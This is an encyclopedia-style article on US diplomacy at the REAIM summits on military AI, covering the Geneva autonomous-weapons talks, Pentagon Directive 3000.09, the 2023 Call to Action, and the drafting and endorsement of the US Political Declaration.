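# The United States at the REAIM summits on military AI, The Hague 2023 and Seoul 2024

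## The Pentagon policies and the Geneva talks that preceded the summits

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits, founded by the Netherlands and South Korea, on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The first summit was in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. US officials used the Hague summit to launch their own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. They endorsed the Seoul summit's document but declined to endorse the one from A Coruña.

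Companies, academics, think tanks and civil society groups attend the REAIM summits alongside governments, which is unusual for a meeting about arms. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists three aims for the first summit: to move military AI up the political agenda, to get these participants working on next steps, and to spread knowledge of good practice. The hosts did not invite Russia, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law.

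Each summit ends with a document that governments may publicly endorse. They do not ratify it, and it is not legally binding. This non-binding approach leaves militaries room to adapt as the technology changes. It also implies that existing international law is adequate for military AI, which diplomats in Geneva had been arguing about for years before the first summit.

### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-linked treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. The group deals only with weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, so it doesn't cover most military uses of AI.

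Members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The experts produced guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019. By 2023 they still had not agreed on a definition of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" or on whether their work should end in a treaty.

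Most governments want a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. A common proposal would ban those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate the rest. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed. The count comes from campaigners, but the American Society of International Law note, written three years earlier, also found a clear majority in favour.

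At the convention's review conference in December 2021, the consensus rule kept the majority from starting treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel chiefly responsible. Human Rights Watch co-founded the treaty campaign and is hardly neutral, but the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* gave much the same account and singled out Russia and the United States.

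The United States holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, and that states need guidance on applying it rather than new prohibitions. In 2021 the US delegation proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. In May 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles on prohibited weapons, distinction (telling civilians from combatants), proportionality, precautions and accountability. The sponsors based the draft on conclusions the Geneva group had already accepted, and presented it as a clarification of existing law. The group adopted neither this draft nor any rival proposal, and agreed only on four sets of non-binding conclusions.

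Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree about whether a weapon could comply with it and still be unacceptable. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called machines that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant". He objects to delegating the decision to a machine, however accurate it is. Michael Horowitz, who then ran Pentagon policy on AI and autonomy, gave the American view in an interview published by the Washington think tank CSIS as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He argued that forces must follow humanitarian law whether or not a weapon is autonomous, and that autonomy in itself would probably not be the reason for US concern about a Russian system.

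The deadlock has outlasted the first two summits. In November 2023 the members told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). That mandate was in force when ministers met in Seoul. In November 2026 another review conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Lex International, described US and Russian delegates gradually cutting down the text over the week. Russia refused the word "negotiate" on the last night.

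At REAIM, no single government can veto a text. A government that dislikes one can decline to endorse it, and the others can go ahead. The summits also cover intelligence, logistics, planning and decision support, and the United States already had a good deal of written policy on military AI in this broad sense when it arrived in The Hague.

### The five principles and the 2022 pathway

The Pentagon calls its approach "responsible AI" and traces it to the department's AI strategy of 2018. In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles, which an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board, had spent 15 months drafting. They cover both combat and non-combat uses. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* defines them as follows:

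- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was made and operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
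- Governable: engineers design AI to do its intended job, with the means to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves.

These statements are broad, and words like "appropriate" leave much to whoever applies them, but they went further than US diplomats would later accept in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that references to reliability and traceability were removed from the experts' report of September 2026 after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes.

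In June 2022 the Pentagon issued a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, its plan for putting its five AI principles into practice. Nobody can test whether a weapon is "governable" until someone defines the test, so Pentagon policy requires the head of research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and the pathway. The ideas had already spread to NATO, whose principles for military AI, published in October 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's.

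### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out the rules on autonomy in weapons. The first version dates from November 2012, when no other country had published so detailed a policy. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the update on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague.

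The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So a homing missile fired at a chosen tank is semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous.

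Designers of both kinds of weapon must ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or unguided munitions.

On top of ordinary testing and legal checks, autonomous weapons need approval from some of the most senior people in the department, unless they belong to one of four exempt categories:

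- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, again against materiel only;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Exempt weapons still go through the normal acquisition process, and programme staff are supposed to document why the exemption applies. A commander who wants to use one outside its exempt role needs specific approval.

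For everything else, the sponsoring service sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, marked for the Director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The first review comes before formal development, which for a major programme means the Milestone B acquisition stage. Three officials must approve: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the system within limits of time and place, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimises failures. They also check that plans exist for testing and for meeting the AI principles, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

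The second review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief and joins the other two officials, who now need evidence rather than plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need adequate training and an interface they can readily understand. The officials also require monitoring for changes in data or surroundings that could cause failures, and a full legal review.

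An approved weapon goes back through both reviews if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. However, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

Horowitz said in the CSIS interview that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any systems". A weapon that selects human targets by itself can go ahead if the officials approve it at both stages.

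### What the update changed, and the objections to it

The core of the policy stayed the same, according to the Pentagon's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz told reporters that the revision consisted of "clarifications and refinements", and that department rules called for an update every ten years or so anyway (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). A year later, at CSIS, he called the revision mostly good governance. Some people outside the Pentagon suspected it of secretly building killer robots, while some inside believed that the old directive prohibited autonomous weapons. The new version came with a flow chart and a working group that assembles the papers for each review but makes no decisions. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought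 these additions had turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without any major new limit on the weapons.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic saw the directive's continuity with the 2012 version as a missed opportunity. They objected that it contained no prohibitions, that officials could waive the review, and that nobody had explained what an "appropriate" level of human judgment was or who would determine it. They also criticised several wording changes, including the removal of the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official replied that "control" had caused confusion about how it differed from "judgment". US delegates had repeatedly objected to the same word in Geneva, so the edit brought the directive closer to the US negotiating position. It changed less in practice, because designers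 must still guard against interference by unauthorised parties.

A second, weaker complaint concerned the wording of a new definition of "unintended engagement". Human Rights Watch feared that it would cover strikes on the wrong target but not unintended harm near the intended one. However, the full definition still includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

The critics' point about secrecy is harder to answer. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When civil society groups asked in January 2023 whether any had gone through it since, an official declined to discuss individual systems. There may have been nothing to review, since the Congressional Research Service noted that the United States was not known to be developing such weapons. But outsiders still have no case that shows how this demanding procedure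 works in practice. Horowitz replied to doubts of this kind that the military has the strongest interest of anyone in weapons that behave predictably. That is a fair answer to concerns about reliability, but it does not address the objection that even a reliable weapon should not choose which people to attack.

### Who does what in Washington

The State Department conducts the diplomacy. Its under secretary for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, spoke for the United States in The Hague, where the department issued the Political Declaration. Much of the substance came from the Pentagon, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handled policy on AI and autonomy, along with hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology. Colin Kahl, then under secretary for policy, had created the office, and Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022 to run it.

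The job of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is to get the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Horowitz told CSIS that the CDAO leads on how the department uses AI, while the policy office leads on what the AI is for and how it fits with national strategy and the rest of the government. Their work overlaps, since the CDAO also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons and has a seat on the working group that supports the senior review.

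In 2023 the Pentagon merged Horowitz's office with the one that handles the policy side's part in the defence budget and planning guidance, and Horowitz became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities. The officials who wrote the rules for autonomous weapons now also had a say in what the military would buy. They worked on Replicator, an initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to compete with China. Horowitz said in January 2024 that it was on schedule. Directive 3000.09 was still US policy when officials went to Seoul that September, as it had been at The Hague, but the department was now trying to field autonomous systems in the thousands.

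## The Hague, February 2023: the joint Call to Action and the American launch

The summit in The Hague goes back to a motion that the Dutch parliament passed in 2021. The motion called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* describes a milder request, for ministries to look into the need for a legal framework. The government eventually hosted a conference whose outcome is not binding.

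Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* recounts that the Netherlands presented a roadmap for the summit at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then consulted other governments region by region and held talks with industry. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 delegates, while PRIO, an Oslo peace research institute that sent two researchers, reported 2,500 from 100 countries.

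About 25 panels were open to the public. Their most common topics were how people and machines should work together in combat and how much control people should keep. Amnesty International asked delegates to sign a petition for a ban on killer robots, and companies displayed robot dogs. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private.

The organisers left Russia out after its invasion of Ukraine almost a year earlier, and Ukraine did not attend either, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, thought the war dominated the discussion too much. "Because of Ukraine, everyone here thinks of themselves as the good guy," she told BNN Bloomberg, and she warned that countries can change in volatile times.

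### What the Call to Action asks of states

The REAIM Call to Action has 25 points. The first 16 mostly record what the endorsing states recognise or affirm, and the last nine contain the call itself. These four give a fair idea of how much it asks:

- Point 6: states undertake to keep people responsible and accountable for military decisions in which AI plays a part.
- Point 8: states recognise that adopting AI too slowly may put them at a military disadvantage, while adopting it without enough research and testing may cause inadvertent harm.
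- Point 12: states reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".
- Point 19: the text invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI.

Point 6 comes closest to a commitment. Point 19 required nothing new of the United States, which already had all three. The clause about human limitations in point 12 could be a warning that hurried operators supervise poorly, or an excuse for less supervision when machines act faster than people can. Courthouse News took it as a caveat and compared it to a remark by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who told the summit that a human always has to make the decision and then added that "there are exceptions".

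The word "weapon" does not appear in the text. Human rights experts and academics complained that it failed to address AI-guided drones, "slaughterbots" that kill without human intervention, or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. The last complaint was slightly unfair because the preamble lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns, though none of the 25 points proposes anything to prevent it.

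Teeratanabodee (2023), an analyst at a Singapore think tank, added in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* that the Call's wording did not distinguish logistics software from killer robots, which need different rules. The Call also contained no plans whose progress the next summit could check. And although it stresses that companies and civil society must be involved, they had no part in drafting it. Just Security agreed that the text was unspecific but saw some political value in it, since 57 governments had committed to keeping the subject on the international agenda. As follow-up, South Korea said it would host a second summit, and the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced a Global Commission to work out how to define and govern military AI.

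### Who endorsed it

The official list, published by the Government of the Netherlands, has 57 names, including the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. This figure is safer than the 60 or "more than 60" given in news reports from the day. The difference is probably due to timing. Journalists repeated the number announced at the close of the summit on 16 February, while the list is dated 21 February, by which time the hosts could have confirmed each name.

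China is on the list of countries that endorsed the Call to Action, although some later reports wrongly say that it stayed out in 2023. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, attended the summit and made clear that Beijing preferred to work through the United Nations. He said that China had already sent the UN two papers on regulating military AI, and that the issue "requires the united response of all countries" (Corder (2023), in *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*). The Dutch had not invited Russia to the summit, and at the UN no host can exclude a country in that way. China gave up little by endorsing the Call, because the text encourages discussion "at the multilateral level".

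Brazil, India and South Africa attended but did not endorse the Call to Action. Israel and Austria are also missing from the list of endorsers. Courthouse News could not establish on the day why about 20 of the governments present had not endorsed it.

Support for a treaty may explain some of the absences. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) named six governments that had proposed negotiating a ban on lethal autonomous weapons: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Spain. Of the six, only Spain endorsed the Call. But Chile, which had joined Austria and Brazil in proposing treaty negotiations in 2018, also endorsed it, so a government could evidently support both. India and Israel had helped to block a treaty in Geneva and must have had other reasons for not endorsing the Call.

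### Jenkins's speech and "responsible speed"

The United States endorsed the Call to Action and launched its own Political Declaration on the same day. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department presented the Declaration in a keynote speech to the ministers. She said that governments had an obligation to create "strong norms of responsible behavior" for a technology whose military uses would keep changing, and that the Declaration could become "a focal point for international cooperation". She invited all states to join in. The Declaration would remain a US document for the time being, but the United States would keep seeking comments from other governments.

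Jenkins called the launch "the spirit of the summit coming to life". Yet neither document mentions the other, and Just Security found the relationship between them unclear. The American text was more specific, with 12 guidelines on matters such as testing, training and legal review.

In the same speech Jenkins said that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed". She meant that attempts to harness AI's benefits had to come with a focus on safe behaviour that complies with the law of war.

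Michael Horowitz had used the phrase "responsible speed" nine months earlier, in May 2022, a month into his job at the Pentagon. Inside Defense reported that he urged the military, at a symposium called Nexus 22, to develop and adopt new technologies at that pace. He said everybody wanted the department to go faster, "and that's right", but AI in particular needed sufficient safety and testing.

Jenkins probably got the phrase from Horowitz, whose office's work included diplomacy on emerging technology. Horowitz later told CSIS that the Declaration showed a "through line" from Pentagon policy to foreign policy, and his interviewer, Gregory Allen, described the Declaration as a collaboration between the Defense and State Departments. The phrase presupposes that armed forces will adopt AI and concerns only how they should do it. Point 8 of the Call to Action rests on the same assumption, which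 treaty campaigners do not accept for every weapon.

The Pentagon also took part in preparations for the summit. Diane Staheli, chief of responsible AI at its Chief Digital and AI Office, described the department's work to a workshop of fifty experts in Amsterdam on 31 October and 1 November 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands. The Pentagon's role at the summit itself is less clear. Just Security mentions that the United States shared its experience of putting responsible AI into practice, but does not name a speaker. Corder and Courthouse News quoted Jenkins but nobody from the Pentagon.

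### The dispute over the launch

Campaigners attacked the Declaration within hours. Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots wrote that no state had taken such a backward position in years, and accused Washington of trying to "radically undermine" the effort to establish a treaty (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*). The campaign's response, *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), objected that the text prohibited nothing, not even systems that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and set no limits on where, for how long or on what scale an autonomous weapon could operate. The United States and five allies had already proposed in writing in Geneva that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited and others regulated, so the campaign considered the Declaration a step back from the United States' own position. It also objected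 that both documents came out at the closing ceremony, when participants could no longer discuss them properly.

The campaign overstated some of this. It said that the text ignored reliability and traceability, but under two of the 12 guidelines, states should test systems rigorously and use methods and data that others can audit. The United States had not abandoned its earlier position either, since in May 2023 it co-sponsored the draft articles in Geneva that included a section on prohibited weapons. The campaign's central complaint, that the Declaration permits any autonomous weapon a state can develop within existing law, was accurate.

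The Arms Control Association was more favourable and called the plan "constructive but inadequate". Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, found the principles commendable but warned that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, similarly said that the Call to Action had no enforcement mechanism and that its extra language made it harder to see the way to a binding instrument.

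Criticism also came from the opposite direction. In the Duke University post *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023), the retired Air Force lawyer Charlie Dunlap warned the United States against accepting limits that the law does not require, because they could hobble its commanders in a large war against an enemy that also had AI. Dunlap opposed a treaty and welcomed the Declaration as "an admirable step to preempt attempts to regulate" the technology against American interests. Like Stop Killer Robots, he thought the text could head off a treaty, although he was not speaking for the government.

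The same post quotes Michael Schmitt, a prominent scholar of the law of armed conflict, who warns that governments may conclude that their existing legal duty to review new weapons is voluntary if it appears in a list of voluntary best practices.

Jenkins replied to the critics that shared "rules of the road" would make military AI more transparent and predictable, and that any interested country could help build a consensus around them. On the day of the launch, Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the Declaration a "building block", according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. She added that it needed supporters beyond NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

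In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, Kahn (2023) proposed an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War precedent. In the 1970s American and Soviet leaders calmed tensions between their navies by agreeing rules for unplanned encounters at sea. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, Kahn (2024) placed the Declaration in the same tradition, describing it as a confidence-building measure, meaning an arrangement for sharing information and clarifying intentions so that rivals do not stumble into war. The Washington–Moscow hotline and the advance notice of troop movements agreed at Helsinki in 1975 each dealt with a narrow part of that danger and together reduced it, so on this view a modest text is worth having if other measures follow.

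The analogy is imperfect because the Cold War measures worked between the two main adversaries, whereas Russia was absent from The Hague and China had backed only the vaguer Call to Action.

There was also a practical case for moving quickly. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, pointed out that treaties are hard to update when civilian technology changes so fast and finds new uses. A Japanese system built to sort pastries, for example, was identifying cancer cells within a few years. Depp (2023), in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, argued that widely accepted norms could serve as the blueprint for a later treaty, and that treaty talks had in any case stalled because the United States, Russia and China had obstructed them. That argument is reasonable from an outside analyst but would have been awkward for Washington to make, since it had helped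 cause the deadlock.

Each side could cite events in 2023 to support its case. The critics could point out that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, more than 80 states wanted to negotiate binding rules. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument. In July the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude one by 2026. These events also suggest that the American launch did the treaty campaign little harm. The main obstacles to a treaty were still in Geneva, as before the summit.

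Supporters of non-binding rules could point to the Call to Action, which won 57 endorsements after a few months of preparation, while the Geneva experts had needed three years to produce 11 guiding principles. But the Call won support quickly partly because it was so undemanding. The Declaration was more demanding, and the United States launched it as the only signatory. It had still announced no others by the end of October, but in November, with a revised text, it announced 31 endorsing states. Nine months was still fast by Geneva's standards. Kahn's further claim, that such texts add up to norms over time, was harder to judge in 2023, when the endorsing states had not yet met.

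## The text of the Political Declaration and the states that endorsed it

In November 2023, other governments endorsed a revised version of the text Jenkins had presented in The Hague nine months earlier. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It has an opening paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J, six promises by the endorsing states, and working definitions of AI and autonomy.

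Most of the measures began as Pentagon policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* described the February version as "internationalizing" the responsible AI texts of the Pentagon and NATO. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said the Declaration built on more than a decade of work on AI ethics and autonomous weapons (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

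The best guide to the Declaration's wording is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a clause-by-clause commentary by two Pentagon officials. Shawn Steene is an adviser on autonomous weapons policy, and Chris Jenks is the senior law-of-war adviser to the US Army's top lawyer. Only Steene helped develop the Declaration. They wrote the commentary partly to promote the Declaration, so they explain its wording more than they question it.

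In the Political Declaration, "military AI capabilities" covers autonomous weapons as well as systems used for payroll, recruitment, promotions, intelligence analysis and helping commanders make decisions. This breadth accounts for some of the text's vagueness, since the same ten measures have to apply to both accounting software and missiles.

### Four clauses and their Pentagon sources

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives all twelve points of the February version. Four of them show how the wording travelled from the Pentagon to the final text:

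| Subject | Pentagon source | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | "Equitable" principle: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias |
| Auditing | "Traceable" principle: relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit methods, data sources and documentation | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | The same items, "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
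| Shutdown | "Governable" principle: the means to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a misbehaving system | States should design both abilities into military AI | "Appropriate safeguards", with both abilities as examples |
| Senior oversight | Directive 3000.09: named officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding | Senior officials oversee all high-consequence military AI | Senior officials "effectively and appropriately" oversee high-consequence military AI |

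Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, took the change from "deliberate" to "proactive" in the wording on bias as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. The word may simply have come from NATO. Steene and Jenks note that NATO's principle on bias already called for "proactive steps", and many of the endorsing states are NATO members.

Steene and Jenks defend "minimize" because nobody can eliminate unintended bias completely. The word leaves open how much bias is tolerable in a particular system, and who decides. They defend "unintended" because a military may want some biases. For example, it could design a program for screening promotion candidates to favour air defence specialists or people who speak a foreign language. But a state that deliberately builds in a more objectionable bias does not go against this measure either. Any objection would have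 to rest on international law, which measure B covers, or on the state's own laws.

The word "relevant" appears in measures E and F. Measure E says "relevant personnel" should exercise appropriate care. The qualifier is sensible because different people develop, deploy and use a given system and most staff do none of these things, but it leaves each military to decide who counts. Under measure F, only "relevant defense personnel" need to be able to audit a system. Steene and Jenks state that this gives no such role to anyone outside a country's own defence establishment, which rules out parliaments, journalists and allies. Depp welcomed the addition of "transparent" as a stronger commitment. It is stronger within a defence ministry, but the February text had not limited who could do the auditing.

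The shutdown clause became weaker. The February text said states should design military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate it. Measure J of the later text gives that ability as one example of an appropriate safeguard. A state could therefore field a system with no off switch and still comply if it judged its other safeguards sufficient. Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should be more stringent when the possible consequences of failure are more serious. Their example is a space rocket with AI that monitors the launch and can trigger self-destruction faster than a human controller could.

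Measure C, on senior oversight, is broader than Directive 3000.09 but much less detailed. It covers any "high-consequence" military AI, which could include software that recommends targets, whereas the directive's senior reviews apply only to autonomous weapons. Unlike the directive, the Declaration doesn't name the officials, set when they must give approval or list what they must check, and it leaves "high-consequence" undefined. Steene and Jenks offer the American reviews as one example of what a state might do. They point out that measure C covers development and deployment but not use, and they treat use as a matter for the measures on legal compliance, care and training.

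### From twelve points to ten

The revised list keeps ten of the twelve February points as separate points and drops the other two, so Kahn's statement that the revision consolidated twelve principles into ten is inexact. The revision removed a clause on nuclear weapons altogether. It moved a pledge to continue discussions, which Depp thought the drafters had abandoned, to the six promises at the end. It also cut a sentence from that pledge saying that the discussions should include how to apply the practices to exports of military AI.

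The revised text also added that states should consider how AI could help them implement humanitarian law and protect civilians, and that training should reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking.

In April 2024 an interviewer asked Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, about reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. Stewart would not discuss the reports but said countries should take steps to prevent automation bias, according to Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024). Israel had not endorsed the Declaration when Depp wrote in March 2024. It had done so by late October, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’*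 (2024).

In the February version, the appropriate care that personnel should exercise included "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase at the heart of Directive 3000.09. Measure E of the final version still calls for appropriate care but omits the phrase. Depp overlooked this change in considering all the changes either improvements or very minor, apart from the loss of the nuclear clause. The opening paragraph still mentions a responsible human chain of command, and under measure G the people who use or approve a system should have enough training to make "context-informed judgments". But the Declaration no longer has any general standard for how much a person should decide. Human Rights Watch had criticised the phrase in the directive as undefined, so the practical loss may be small. Steene and Jenks comment only on the final wording and do not explain the removal.

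A smaller change affected when states were to apply the measures. In the opening paragraph of the February version, published under the same title (U.S. Department of State, 2023), they were to do so "across the life cycle" of a system. In November this became "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle", another use of "relevant" that gives governments some discretion.

### The nuclear clause

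The second point of the February version calls for people to stay involved in and in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and intelligence that leaders rely on. This clause did not come from the Pentagon's AI principles or from Directive 3000.09.

The American Society of International Law note called this clause the only significant innovation in the text. It traced the wording to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in July 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments had made the commitment about their own weapons, and the February Declaration would have extended it to every endorsing state.

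The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, had also included a commitment to human involvement. Horowitz told CSIS that this put in writing what several senior officers had already strongly implied. He invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment and said he could not comment on whether China or Russia had given any private signals.

The revised text of November 2023 no longer included the clause. Jenkins explained at the launch event on 13 November that consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear systems needed "much more discussion", according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. This explanation does not specify which allies had doubts or what the doubts were.

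Removing the clause did not change American, British or French policy, since their 2022 commitment still stood. Most endorsing states have no nuclear weapons. The clause would have mattered more if China or Russia had accepted it, but neither endorsed the Declaration. Kahn proposed a separate commitment among the nuclear powers and thought it could be "an easy win". Depp suggested pursuing it in the regular talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but expected resistance from Russia. The wording reappeared in the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in September 2024.

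### Who wrote the Declaration

Accounts differ on who wrote the Declaration. The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile of Horowitz, states that he wrote it while on loan to the Pentagon from the university. Horowitz described it at CSIS as a collaboration across the US government. Steene and Jenks credit civilian and military staff in the Defense and State Departments, "along with allies and partners". In March 2024 Breaking Defense amended an article to clarify that the Declaration was part of a whole-of-government approach, not just a State Department initiative.

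The university has an interest in crediting its own professor, but Horowitz may have drafted much of the original text, which drew heavily on policies his office handled. The November version almost certainly had more than one author, since Depp attributes most of the changes to negotiations over individual words as other countries joined.

### The endorsing states

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements in London on 1 November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. News reports and official statements gave slightly different totals, mainly because some included the United States and others did not. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) stated that 31 nations "have joined the United States", which makes 32, and Steene and Jenks also give 32. A WIRED article, republished as CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023),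 counted 31 including the United States, but the White House figure is safer to use.

The same problem arose on 13 November. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, gave the number of countries that had joined the American effort, while Breaking Defense later gave 46 with the United States included. Vergun reported 47 endorsing states nine days later. The main counts, adjusted to include the United States where the source left it out, are as follows:

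| Date | Endorsing states | Is the United States included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None announced | Not applicable | *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Yes, with 31 others | White House |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | Yes, with 45 others | Breaking Defense |
| 9 January 2024 | 51 | Yes | CSIS |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | Yes, with 53 others | Arms Control Today |
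| 27 November 2024 | 58 | Probably | Su and colleagues |

The last figure comes from the State Department's list of endorsing states and probably includes the United States, as the department's earlier totals did. Endorsements came quickly in the first two weeks and then slowed sharply, with only four more states joining in the eight months after March 2024.

A State Department official's claim to Breaking Defense that the endorsers were not the "usual suspects" from NATO is partly true. More than half were European when Depp wrote, but Kahn found endorsers from all five of the UN's regional groups. They included Japan, Singapore, Bahrain, Turkey, Ukraine, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and San Marino, and later Panama and Ethiopia. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries did not endorse the declaration. Neither Norway, a close NATO ally, nor the Philippines,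 where Depp thought the United States might want to base autonomous systems, endorsed it either.

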